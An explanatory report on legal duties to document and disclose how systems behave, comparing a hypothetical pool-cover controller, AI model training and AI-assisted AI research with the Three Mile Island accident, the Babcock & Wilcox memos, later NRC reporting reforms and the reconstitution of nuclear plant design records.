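# Regulatory duties to document and disclose how a system behaves

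## The elements of a duty to disclose how a system behaves

Many governments require the makers of dangerous or complicated products to document how those products behave and to disclose this to regulators, buyers or operators. Several of the best-known disclosure rules followed disasters. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects around 1960. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant partially melted down in 1979. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control function missing from the pilots' manuals pushed their noses down. Since 2024, the European Union and some US states have written comparable rules for artificial intelligence.

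The rules are worded very differently across industries, but they have the same few parts. Naming those parts makes the rules easier to compare.

### Three parties and what each of them knows

The *designer* is the organization that develops a system and applies for its approval (for AI, the developer). The *certifier* is the public body, or its delegate, that must approve the system before use. The *operator* is the person or organization that runs the system, such as an airline and its pilots, a power plant's control-room staff, or a company that deploys an AI model. Some products have no certifier, so the designer reports to the public or to an office that can act only after the product is in use.

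A hypothetical motorized cover for hotel swimming pools has a controller with two rules. The first closes the cover to save heat if the water cools by more than two degrees in an hour. The second stops the cover when an optical sensor detects something in the way, but if the sensor reports a fault, the controller ignores it and keeps closing the cover. The engineers added that exception because a dirty lens would otherwise leave the pool open all night, and small children could fall in.

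Suppose the maker describes the heat-saving rule in the technical file for the national safety office but leaves it out of the hotel's manual because it thinks the rule would only confuse people. The designer and the certifier then know about the rule but the operator doesn't, and a lifeguard who sees the cover start to move won't know why. For the hotel, the rule is a *hidden feature*, which is a function or behavior of a system that its operators, its certifier or both did not know about. If the maker had also left the rule out of the technical file, it would be hidden from the safety office too. Sometimes only the operator knows about a behavior, as when a pool attendant notices that the cover twitches in thunderstorms and never mentions it to anyone.

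A law that requires people to disclose what they know can't protect swimmers from behavior that nobody knows about. Suppose a cold downpour cools the water and blinds the sensor, so that both rules apply at once and the cover closes over anyone still swimming. Both rules are in the program, and an engineer could justify either one, but no one at the maker, the safety office or the hotel has ever considered them together.

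### The five elements

Imagine that a legislature responds with this sentence: "The maker of a pool cover must tell the safety office, before the first sale, of every condition known to it in which the cover moves without a command, or pay a fine of up to $50,000." It contains the five elements by which one can describe any duty of this sort:

- who owes the duty (the maker);
- who receives the information (the safety office);
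- what the maker must disclose (the conditions in which the cover moves by itself);
- what triggers the duty (the maker's knowledge, with a deadline at the first sale);
- what penalty backs it (the fine).

Changing any one element gives a different law. If the law names only "the safety office" as the recipient, the maker can comply in full without informing the lifeguard. The penalty matters as much as the wording, because without one, disclosure depends on the designer's goodwill. Besides fining a designer, a state can refuse or withdraw approval, prosecute individuals for false statements, or let injured people sue. For a company with a single product, losing approval may be far worse than any fine the law sets.

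The "what" needs more care because "documentation" can mean three different things. A *description of the parts* lists the system's components, such as the motor, sensor, wiring and program. A *statement of behavior* describes what the system does and when, for example that the cover closes when the water cools quickly. The *design rationale* gives the designer's reasons for building the system one way and not another, such as the worry about children that led to the sensor exception.

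A designer can supply any of these without the others. The safety office could have every circuit diagram and still not know what the controller does in a storm. The hotel needs the statement of behavior but not the diagrams. The rationale is mostly for people who work on the system later. An engineer who inherits the controller might see a rule that tells it to ignore its own safety sensor, assume the rule is a mistake, and delete it, which would leave the pool open at night again. If the reason were on file, the engineer would look for a fix that deals with both dangers.

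Someone can also document behavior without giving a rationale, for example by running the cover a thousand times in varied weather and recording the results. Such records are *behavioral evidence*, meaning evidence from tests or use that shows what a system does but not why.

The outcome of the downpour case depends on what triggers the duty. The invented statute creates a *knowledge-triggered duty*, so the maker did not have to disclose a problem it did not know about. Such a rule is easy to comply with and punishes only concealment, but it also gives the maker a reason not to test, since it does not have to report what it never finds out. Knowledge is also harder to prove in a larger company, where it may be unclear whether "the maker" knew of a problem that one technician suspected and mentioned in an email.

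A legislature can write "known to it, or which it should have known" instead, so that ignorance no longer excuses a failure to disclose. The difficulty is then deciding, usually after an accident and with hindsight, what a competent designer would have found. There may be decades of ordinary practice to compare with for pool covers, but almost none for a new kind of technology.

The remaining option is to order a test and require the designer to report whatever it reveals. This is a *duty to investigate*, which means a duty to test or analyze a system to find out facts that are not yet known. It avoids disputes about what anyone knew, but it uncovers only what the test can detect. Suppose the safety office prescribes a trial with a dummy in the water on a dry day. The cover stops as it should and the maker files a truthful report, but the danger remains because nobody thought to test the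 cover in rain.

### How developers make an AI model

In the pool cover example, an engineer could have found the missing fact in an afternoon by reading the two rules side by side. Current AI models have no such rules to read because of how developers make them.

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computation runs on *weights*, many billions of numbers that start out random. Developers gather *data*, chiefly a vast quantity of text, and then run *training*, an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights. At each step the training program takes a passage from the data and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. It computes a penalty, the loss:

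L = −log *p*

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves it a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂L/∂*w*

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this an enormous number of times over batches of passages. Next comes post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refining a model for specific tasks after the main training on data. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

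People can specify everything about how a model is trained, including the training program, the data, the loss and the graders, but they do not write its weights. No engineer decides that a particular weight should be 0.0313 or writes a line that reads "if the user is angry, apologize." If the finished model does apologize to angry users, that behavior comes from billions of small adjustments, none of which anyone made with apologies in mind. Researchers can trace some behaviors partway back into the weights, but no developer can read off a complete list of what its model will do, so developers have to run the model and observe it.

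So a developer may have a complete description of the parts, including the exact value of every weight, and still know less about the model's behavior than the pool-cover company knew about its product. The design rationale is also less informative. A developer can explain why it added more computer code to the training data, but that reason may have little to do with why the model behaves oddly in a conversation a year later.

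### When AI chooses the recipe

Everything so far assumes that people chose the recipe. AI systems increasingly choose parts of it, which removes a second layer of human authorship.

Some of this is routine. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University. Participants included staff of leading AI companies. Developers were already using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a future model would train. He could not have made nearly that many by himself, and he probably could not have examined them all closely.

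*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a more thorough case. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so this is not yet an example of AI designing a commercial product. However, people could give reasons for the training method's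 goal and scoring, but had no reasons of their own for its design.

The table sets the pool cover beside the two kinds of model.

| | Pool-cover controller | Model trained by a recipe people chose | Model trained by a recipe AI chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the parts | Diagrams and program | Weights, training code, data | Weights, training code, data |
| Statement of behavior | From reading the rules, and from tests | Almost entirely from tests and use | Almost entirely from tests and use |
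| Design rationale | Engineers' reasons for each rule | People's reasons for the recipe, seldom for a given behavior | People's reasons for the goal; for the method, at most what the AI recorded |

Real models fall somewhere between the last two columns, and where they fall matters. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 17, 2026, reports that, by Anthropic's figures for August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and works with people on more than 90% of it. No part that the company measured runs fully autonomously. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that "leads" means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, and Claude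 models then judged how automated each one was. The results deserve some caution because Claude was rating its own role, but the rise since March is too steep for a modest bias in the rating to explain.

Figures from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are more mixed. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company reported in November that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, adds that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In late 2026, people at both companies still mostly set the goals, and AI makes a growing share of the decisions about how to reach them.

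Toner and colleagues expected this shift to leave fewer outputs that a human can read and less time to review them. In Anthropic's account, an employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The remark fits that expectation, though it is only an anecdote.

Anthropic and OpenAI released these numbers by choice. Of the five elements, their disclosures have a sender, a recipient and some content, but no trigger and no penalty, and the companies decide what to leave out. When the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. OpenAI wants the law to require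 companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

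## Three Mile Island and the duty to pass on operating experience

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which designed the reactor, had described in writing the operator mistake that caused most of the damage. An engineer at another utility had also described it, and several staff members at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had come close. None of their warnings reached the control room. B&W already had a legal duty to report defects, so the accident tested both the wording of that duty and how information moved within a company.

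### How a leak can look like too much water

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor. In this type of reactor, pumps drive water through the hot core and on to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water (the feedwater) to make steam for the turbine. The cooling water is about 600°F, and the plant keeps it liquid by holding it at roughly 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi). That pressure comes from the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the cooling loop by a pipe. The tank holds water with a cushion of steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high.

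The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core itself, so operators judged how much coolant they had from the level in the pressurizer. Let *W* be the volume of water in the whole system, *V* the volume of the loop outside the pressurizer, and *S* the volume of any steam in that loop. The volume of water in the pressurizer is then

*P* = *W* − (*V* − *S*)

In normal running the loop contains no steam, so the water level in the pressurizer rises and falls with the total amount of water, and the gauge is a good guide to that total. But if a leak removes 10 cubic meters of water while boiling fills 15 cubic meters of the loop with steam, the pressurizer gains 5 cubic meters of water, and the gauge rises while the plant is losing coolant.

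On March 28, 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped. The steam generators could no longer carry heat away, the pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed as the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel misled the operators because it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Coolant escaped through the open valve at the top of the pressurizer, and the pressure kept falling until water in the loop boiled. The steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer.

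Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing cold water into the system (high pressure injection). The operators cut back the flow. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely ("going solid"), because without the steam cushion a small change in water volume causes a large jump in pressure, which can damage pipes and valves. With the gauge high and rising, slowing the pumps seemed prudent. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak by shutting the block valve, a backup valve in the same line. By then much of the core was out of the water, and about half the core melted.

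### The same mistake at Davis-Besse in 1977

Eighteen months earlier, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, another B&W reactor, had gone through nearly the same sequence of events. *Three Mile Island*, Rogovin and Frampton's January 1980 report on an NRC-commissioned inquiry, reconstructs it minute by minute. On the evening of September 24, 1977, a false signal interrupted the feedwater and the relief valve opened. Its control circuit lacked a relay, so the valve opened and shut rapidly until it stuck open.

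After about three minutes the pressure had fallen to 1,600 psi and high pressure injection began. At six minutes the operators stopped it because the pressurizer level had recovered and was still rising. About a minute and a half later, the water in the loop started to boil. By nine minutes the level was off the top of the scale while the pressure was 900 psi, which the operators found very confusing. At about 22 minutes one of them realized from a high pressure alarm in the containment building that the system was leaking, and he shut the block valve. The reactor was new and running at only 9% power, so its fuel gave off little heat after shutdown and was not damaged.

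The operators' procedures conflicted. The emergency procedure they followed on the night of the accident instructed them to throttle the injection to maintain the pressurizer level. Another required them to keep the pressure high enough to prevent steam from forming at the highest point of the piping.

Four groups then looked into the event but did not pool their findings. The NRC's regional inspector knew that the water had boiled, but he treated this as a possible source of damage to the pumps and fuel, did not see that it had raised the pressurizer level, and thought the operators had been right to stop the injection. He also saw no lesson for other plants, since their relief valves came from a different manufacturer. At NRC headquarters, reviewers wrote a note on October 20 asking why the operators had stopped the injection based on the level gauge, but the inspectors on the case never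 received it. B&W's manager at the site filed a problem report that mentioned the stopped injection but left out the operators' confusion, because he wanted to record hardware faults and the sequence of events, not opinions. The operators described their confusion at a meeting with a group of consultants to the utility's president, and at least one said that his training had never shown him a leak in which the level went up. Rogovin and Frampton found no sign that anyone acted on their account.

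### The memos at Babcock & Wilcox

Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer, had spent about two days at Davis-Besse working out the sequence of events. Back at headquarters, his colleague Bert Dunn, who ran the unit that analyzed emergency cooling, pointed out to him that stopping the injection so early could have had serious consequences. A second event at the plant in October, in which the operators kept the injection from starting at all, convinced Kelly to write a memo. He sent it to seven managers on November 1, 1977, proposing new guidance for operators and asking what B&W should tell its customers.

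Kelly got one reply, a handwritten note from Frank Walters in the customer service group. Walters thought the operators had responded correctly given their training, and he worried that Kelly's rule would make reactors fill completely with water. Neither man noticed that they were arguing about different actions. Walters later testified that he had been looking at a different part of the event, about half an hour in, when operators started the pumps by hand and properly stopped them.

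Kelly asked Dunn to try. In a memo of February 9, 1978, Dunn wrote that if the plant had been at full power with well-used fuel, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that water would no longer have covered the core. A week later, after talking to one of Walters's staff, he sent a simpler rule that let operators stop the injection only after a delay and only if the water was more than 50°F below its boiling point. Kelly and Dunn both believed this settled the matter and the guidance would go out to the utilities.

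The new guidance did not go out. Walters still worried about going solid, and in August 1978 his manager, D. F. Hallman, sent a memo about the question to Bruce Karrasch, who headed another group, plant integration, where Kelly worked. The memo asked two narrow questions about going solid and also asked Karrasch's group to decide how operators should use the injection system. Karrasch noticed only the narrow questions. Early in 1979 he answered Hallman orally, saying in effect that he didn't think there was a problem. Hallman later realized that this could mean either that the new guidance was safe to send or that nobody needed it. He was still trying to reach Karrasch to clarify the answer when the accident happened.

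After an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978, B&W wrote to its managers at every site except Three Mile Island about using pressurizer level and pressure together to confirm that the system was full.

### Michelson's analysis

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), identified the problem through calculation. TVA was a federal utility that was buying B&W reactors. In a handwritten paper of September 1977, Michelson examined very small leaks and noted that a reading in the pressurizer did not prove that water covered the core. In a typed version of January 1978, he also described how a full pressurizer might lead an operator to turn off the injection pumps.

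Michelson was also a consultant to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. He gave the handwritten draft to a friend on the committee, Jesse Ebersole, who passed it informally to an NRC supervisor. The supervisor skimmed it, saw nothing new and took no action. The typed version, with its fuller discussion of operators, apparently never went to the NRC. Ebersole also used the draft to write questions for a utility that wanted to build a B&W reactor at Pebble Springs, Oregon. In one of them, he asked how an operator should interpret the pressurizer level. B&W prepared the utility's answers in November 1977, the same month as Kelly's memo, and Dunn wrote the reply to that question himself. He dealt with the physics of small leaks, overlooked the sentence about the operator, and did not connect the question with what he and Kelly had been discussing.

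TVA sent the typed paper to B&W in April 1978. It was one of about 10,000 letters B&W had received from TVA since 1970, about 2,000 of them on plant safety. Robert Jones, the engineer who had to review it, put it aside for more urgent work and replied in January 1979, after Michelson had pressed for an answer. He agreed that operators should not rely on the level alone, but did not treat the point as urgent because he too thought that Dunn's guidance had gone out. Michelson wrote again in February, asking for a response by March 15, but got none before the accident.

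Michelson's paper analyzed a larger reactor model than the one at Three Mile Island, and he testified that even a thorough study by B&W of his technical concerns would not have significantly affected the accident. The paper is sometimes remembered as a prediction of the accident, but only its remark about the operator and the pressurizer gauge applied. The memos by Kelly and Dunn bear more directly on the accident. Rogovin and Frampton concluded that acting on the memos might have prevented the operators' mistake, but they found no evidence that anyone at B&W had deliberately suppressed the concern.

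### The duty that already existed

The federal regulation 10 CFR Part 21 was in force throughout the period of the B&W memos. The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), sent to B&W about a year after the accident, quotes its main provisions. A company that supplies nuclear plants must have procedures for evaluating deviations, or for informing the buyer so that the buyer can have them evaluated. The company must also ensure that any defect is reported to a director or responsible officer, who must notify the NRC on obtaining information "reasonably indicating" a defect or a breach of the rules.

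The duty to tell the NRC thus arises only when a senior person has the relevant knowledge. Kelly and Dunn were well below that level, so they depended on internal procedures to carry their concern upward. Those procedures worked only if someone decided that an issue belonged in them. Dunn testified that he was ready to file a formal safety concern but held back because he believed his informal memo had worked. Michelson considered whether his paper fell under Part 21 and decided that it was too tentative. Both decisions were reasonable for a careful engineer, but together they kept the matter out of the one channel that the law had set up. The provisions also do not mention control-room staff, so a designer could comply in full by informing the NRC and leave it to others to warn the operators.

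After the accident, the NRC enforced the rule against B&W in a notice listing four violations. The first was B&W's failure to process the concern in Kelly's memo. The agency interpreted "defect" broadly here, to include a lack of sufficient instructions for operators. The second and third violations concerned small-leak analyses that B&W had not performed, and the fourth concerned its handling of Michelson's paper. The NRC counted 115 days of violation up to the day of the accident, which at $5,000 a day would have been $575,000. But the law capped penalties at $25,000 in any 30 days, so the NRC proposed a fine of $100,000.

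In *Babcock & Wilcox Reply to NRC Notice of Noncompliance*, Guilbert (1980) denied all four violations but enclosed a check for the full penalty, explaining that a formal dispute would be slow and expensive. The check was "in payment for Items 2 and 3 only", which concerned missing analyses. B&W therefore never accepted a penalty for failing to pass on what Kelly and Dunn knew, and no hearing settled whether missing operator guidance is a defect under Part 21.

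By then B&W had changed its internal procedure. The November 1979 version required every employee to fill in a form on discovering anything that "has or may have safety implications". The licensing department numbered each form and kept the file open until any follow-up was complete, and an employee who wanted to withdraw a concern had to document why. Guilbert argued that a company must still rely on the individual engineer to tell a vague question from a real hazard. Stello (1980), replying for the NRC, considered the changes an improvement but asked for time limits on evaluations. He also wanted B&W to notify the agency as soon as a hazard looked likely to be reportable, so that discussions about who would fund the work could not delay the report.

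According to Guilbert, B&W and the NRC had issued instructions against interrupting the injection by April 4, 1979, one week after the accident. Before the accident, the same advice had been held up for more than a year pending an answer from another department.

### New routes for operating experience

The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) concluded that everyone in the industry had focused on safe design and paid too little attention to the people who run the plants. Designers had considered that operators might fail to act when they should, but had seldom considered that they might take the wrong action. A major 1975 federal study of reactor risk had analyzed a loss of feedwater with a relief valve that fails to close, but had not considered that the operators might turn off the injection of cooling water.

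In May 1980, the NRC collected its proposed remedies in an action plan, NUREG-0660. In November, it sent the utilities *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (NUREG-0737, 1980), which contained the items the Commission had approved by then, with schedules and explanations.

Item I.C.5 of that document addresses the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. It required each utility to write procedures for continually giving operators safety information from their own and other plants, and for including it in their training. The procedures had to state who reviews incoming reports, who receives which kind of information, and how urgent news reaches the staff before the next training course. They also had to ensure that contradictory advice was withheld from operators until someone had resolved it, which might have helped the Davis-Besse operators with their two procedures. The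 utility owes this duty to its own control-room staff.

The NRC wrote a new rule, 10 CFR 50.73, on the event reports that nuclear plants must send it. The rule took effect in 1984 and requires a written report after any of the events it lists, including an automatic reactor shutdown, a condition outside the safety analysis, or a failure that could have disabled a safety function. The deadline was originally 30 days and is now 60. The event itself triggers the duty, so nobody has to decide first whether there is a defect. Davis-Besse had already filed an event report in 1977 under older requirements, so a duty to report would have changed little on its own. The new rule mostly added requirements for the report's contents, which must cover causes, similar earlier events, and operator actions that affected the outcome.

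In July 1979 the Commission approved an office to read the reports, the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, and Michelson became its first director. Rogovin and Frampton supported the idea but criticized the design, because the office could only make recommendations. They predicted that specialists elsewhere in the agency would ignore it and that it would become an "ivory tower". They wanted its recommendations to bind the NRC unless the Commissioners or the head of the relevant department overruled them. The NRC abolished the office in 1999 and divided its work among other departments.

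The utilities meanwhile founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO screens event reports from US and foreign plants and sends its members analyses of the important ones, with recommended actions. Its teams also visit each plant, check whether the staff have carried out those recommendations, and grade the plant. The grades go to the chief executives and affect insurance premiums, so a utility that neglects a warning loses money and standing among its peers. The public does not see the grades, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep confidential the event reports that INPO gives it voluntarily. Supporters say that confidentiality helps people speak more openly, but outsiders cannot easily check how well the system works.

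### Procedures that start from symptoms

Faster warnings would help only with events that had already happened somewhere. The action plan also changed what operators do when they don't understand what is happening.

Older emergency procedures were organized by cause. Operators had to decide whether they faced a leak, a broken steam pipe or something else before opening the matching procedure. At Davis-Besse in 1977 and at Three Mile Island, they misjudged the cause, and every step that followed from the mistake looked sensible. With symptom-based procedures, operators instead check a few conditions that show whether the core is getting what it needs, whatever the cause of the emergency. These include whether the coolant is safely below boiling and whether the steam generators are removing heat. If a condition isn't met, the operators take a set action.

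The most important check is the subcooling margin, the gap between the boiling point of the coolant at its present pressure and its actual temperature:

margin = *T*(boiling at pressure *p*) − *T*(coolant)

Water boils at about 605°F at 1,600 psi and at about 532°F at 900 psi. Coolant at 550°F is therefore 55 degrees below its boiling point at 1,600 psi, but above it at 900 psi. An operator who must keep the injection running until the coolant is more than 50 degrees below boiling will keep it running during a leak like the one at Davis-Besse, without having to know that a valve has stuck or what the pressurizer gauge means. Dunn had proposed essentially this rule in February 1978.

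Before such procedures could be written, the designers had to recalculate how their reactors respond to many combinations of faults and operator actions. The NRC's *Task I.C* records that all four US reactor designers had submitted technical guidelines by 1982, and that in September of that year the NRC published its guidance on turning them into plant procedures. This was in effect a duty to investigate, and it produced facts that reporting alone would not have uncovered.

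### Davis-Besse again, in 1985

On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse plant was running at 90% power when it lost all its feedwater. Both steam generators boiled dry, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and closed twice. It then opened a third time and failed to close when it should have.

According to a later NRC review, the computer display meant to summarize the state of the plant, a requirement introduced after Three Mile Island, was out of service on both channels. A new indicator of the valve's position was working, but it was on a wall several feet from the control panel and the operator did not look at it. The pressure reading seemed steady, so he assumed the valve had closed. He shut the block valve anyway as a precaution, which the review credits to training after Three Mile Island that had made him wary of that valve. The operators restored the feedwater and the core was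 unharmed.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Davis-Besse, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 9% | 97% | 90% |
| Relief valve | Failed open | Stuck open | Failed to close on time at its third opening |
| What led someone to shut the block valve | An alarm, after about 20 minutes | A newly arrived supervisor's suspicion, after more than 2 hours | Training, as a precaution |
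| Core | Undamaged | About half melted | Undamaged |

The training worked even though the equipment meant to inform the operator failed. Other reforms did less well that day. The new procedures, which depended on instruments to show the plant's symptoms, called for emergency cooling by injection once both steam generators were dry, a drastic step that releases radioactive water inside the containment building. The operators did not follow the procedures, partly because the display was down and the steam generator readings were poor, so they did not know that the generators were dry. The NRC had also required plants to have an extra engineer available to advise the operators, but at Davis-Besse he was on call elsewhere and arrived when the event was essentially over. Nobody had tested the relief valve's mechanical operation, or otherwise operated the valve, for two years and nine months.

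One event is limited evidence, and staff at Davis-Besse had more reason than most to remember that valve. The event also added to doubts about how well utilities knew their own plants, and those doubts later led to an industry-wide search for missing design documents.

Broader evidence of the reforms' effects is thin, given their size. The NRC's analysts estimated that the long-term program to improve plant procedures would reduce the frequency of core melting at a pressurized water reactor from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years, at a total cost of about $456 million across the industry. They assumed a 30% cut in human error, so their estimate cannot show whether the procedures worked. Surveys of compliance were mixed. By 1986 only three plants lacked an advisory engineer on shift. But a 1985 survey of six plants found two without a working summary display, even though their owners had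 indicated that they met the requirement, and three more where the display was unavailable too often. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the 1980s and 1990s, but training, equipment, procedures and reporting all changed in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better reporting.

The best-known failure of the system also happened at Davis-Besse. In early 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, discovered that leaking boric acid had nearly eaten through the reactor's steel lid. Other plants had already reported leaks and corrosion of this kind, and the NRC's own review faulted the agency, the plant and the industry for not following up on that experience. The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million and accused the company of willfully failing to give it complete and accurate information, according to the safety trade magazine ISHN. The repair outage lasted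 two years and cost $600 million.

### Too many reports

Even before most of these duties existed, critics said that the industry produced more paper than anyone could read. Rogovin and Frampton found that the NRC's regional inspectors often received too many event reports to study carefully. When a member of the advisory committee remarked in 1977 that Davis-Besse had filed what seemed an abnormally large number of reports, the NRC official briefing the committee said the plant's performance was not unusual. Rogovin and Frampton warned that a rule requiring people to document everything and send it to everyone would produce so much paperwork that it blocked important information. They also recognized that the problem is hard to fix because the importance of a fact may be clear only in hindsight, or only to the person who receives it.

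The volume of paperwork explains some of the lost warnings better than others. Michelson's paper arrived among thousands of letters and waited behind work with firmer deadlines. Kelly's short memo went to seven managers but drew only one reply. Less paperwork might not have helped him, because nobody had the job of giving him a final answer.

The reforms tried to answer the criticism by filtering reports. Item I.C.5 required utilities to keep unimportant material from obscuring what was important. The 1984 rule dropped many routine reports of single component failures and asked for fuller accounts of the remaining events, and INPO screened reports before passing them on. Filtering is risky because someone has to judge which events matter before an accident shows that they do. The inspector who dismissed the Davis-Besse event because other plants had a different make of valve was making such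 a judgment. Rogovin and Frampton advised asking what would have happened in each event if the reactor had been at higher power, or if the operators had taken longer to find the fault. Seriously asking either question about Davis-Besse in 1977 would probably have identified a scenario close to the 1979 accident.

The argument has returned with the current overhaul of US nuclear regulation, which President Trump ordered in May 2025. Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to clarify the rules on reporting defects, update those on reporting nonemergency events at power plants, and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. The NRC's March 2026 list of planned rules, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, includes Part 21 among the regulations this proposal would amend. It also includes a rule titled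 "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". Ebersole had asked through that committee how an operator should interpret the pressurizer level.

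## Recovering lost design reasons at US nuclear plants

In the second half of the 1980s, NRC inspection teams began examining individual safety systems in depth and asking owners to show that each would work in an accident. Many owners could not because, although the equipment was in place, the calculations behind it were missing, out of date or in a contractor's files. Owners had been modifying their plants without knowing how much change the original design could tolerate.

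The NRC study *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (NUREG-1397; Imbro, 1991) describes several of these inspections. At Turkey Point in Florida, the valves controlling the emergency feedwater ran on compressed air, with nitrogen as a backup. Procedures and training assumed that the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes, giving operators that long to bring in more. The plant first tested this assumption after an inspection in late 1985 and found that the supply lasted only six or seven minutes. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, the design information for an emergency cooling system was scattered across documents that were hard to find, and the operators' training material had many errors.

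### Limits and the reasons for them

The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.2 defines a plant's *design basis* as the functions its structures, systems and components must perform, together with the values chosen as limits for their design. These values can come from accepted engineering practice or from an analysis of an accident the equipment must cope with.

For a backup battery, the design basis might be to supply the safety equipment for two hours at no less than 105 volts. That statement includes a function and a limit, but not the reason two hours is long enough or proof that the installed battery can last that long. Some utilities thought the definition required them to keep only the functions and values. Imbro's team thought a fully documented design also needed the analyses that connect those requirements to the drawings and specifications.

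The owner of Fort Calhoun in Nebraska ran into this problem after disconnecting two of the 60 cells in a safety battery to lower the voltage during charging. Suppose the equipment needs at least 105 volts. With *n* cells in a row, each cell must then supply at least

*v* = 105 / *n*

which is 1.75 volts for 60 cells and about 1.81 volts for 58. A cell's voltage falls as it discharges, so the smaller battery reaches its limit sooner. Whether it still lasts long enough depends on how much equipment it feeds, and the owner's load figures dated from 1979 and left out equipment added since. The change may have been harmless, but the owner had no valid calculation to show it.

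Engineers call the spare capacity in a design its margin:

margin = what the equipment can do − what it must do

Someone who knows only the limit cannot tell how much margin is left. None of the six utilities in Imbro's study tracked margin thoroughly. At many plants, designers kept adding electrical loads, believing there was plenty of capacity to spare, until the emergency diesel generators would have had to run above their continuous rating.

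### The check valves at Arkansas Nuclear One

A change at Arkansas Nuclear One was more dangerous. The plant had an emergency feedwater pump driven by a steam turbine, and the turbine's supply line could connect the two steam generators. If a steam pipe breaks, the generator on that side empties through the break, and the other one has to carry heat away from the reactor. The NRC had therefore approved the design on the understanding that it would include check valves, which let steam flow in only one direction.

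The owner later eliminated the check valves because of operational concerns, without considering what they did for safety. In early 1986, inspectors worked out what could follow:

1. A steam pipe breaks, and one generator starts to empty.
2. One of the plant's vital power supplies fails, which leaves the two generators connected through the turbine's steam line.
3. The second generator empties through the same break.
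4. Both generators lose their emergency feedwater.

No such accident happened, but the plant no longer had protection against a single electrical failure during a pipe break, and the people who approved the change had not noticed.

A valve with no obvious purpose, like the pool cover's sensor exception, is easy to remove by mistake. Someone had known the reason for this valve, since the NRC's approval depended on it, but keeping that reason on file could help only if someone consulted it before changing the design. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, likewise says that plants typically lose design bases because they don't adequately control changes to their configuration.

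### How owners rebuilt the record

By 1989 many utilities had started *design reconstitution*, the work of finding or recreating the missing information and checking the plant against it. Imbro's team visited six utilities and General Electric (GE), a reactor designer, for two or three days each.

The work usually began with a search for records. Most owners of early plants had not seen the need to take over the design files when their plants opened, so many records were still with the reactor designer or with the architect-engineer, the firm that designed the rest of the plant. Others were in warehouses and engineers' personal files. Searchers might screen more than a million documents for one plant. They found design reasons in letters, meeting minutes and notes of telephone calls. They could not always tell which component a calculation was about or whether it was the final version.

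Some of the reasons were in another plant's files. Designers often adapted earlier plants, and might, for instance, size a pressure relief tank by scaling up an existing one in proportion to the power *Q* of the reactor core:

*V*(new) = *V*(old) × *Q*(new) / *Q*(old)

The new plant's records would then contain only the scaling, and the analysis that justified the original tank would be somewhere else.

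A utility needed a list of the documents that should exist before it could tell which were missing. Only one of the six utilities had made such a list systematically. It started with each safety function, identified the actions and values the function depended on, and then identified the documents that should support them. The other five could not be sure which calculations they lacked.

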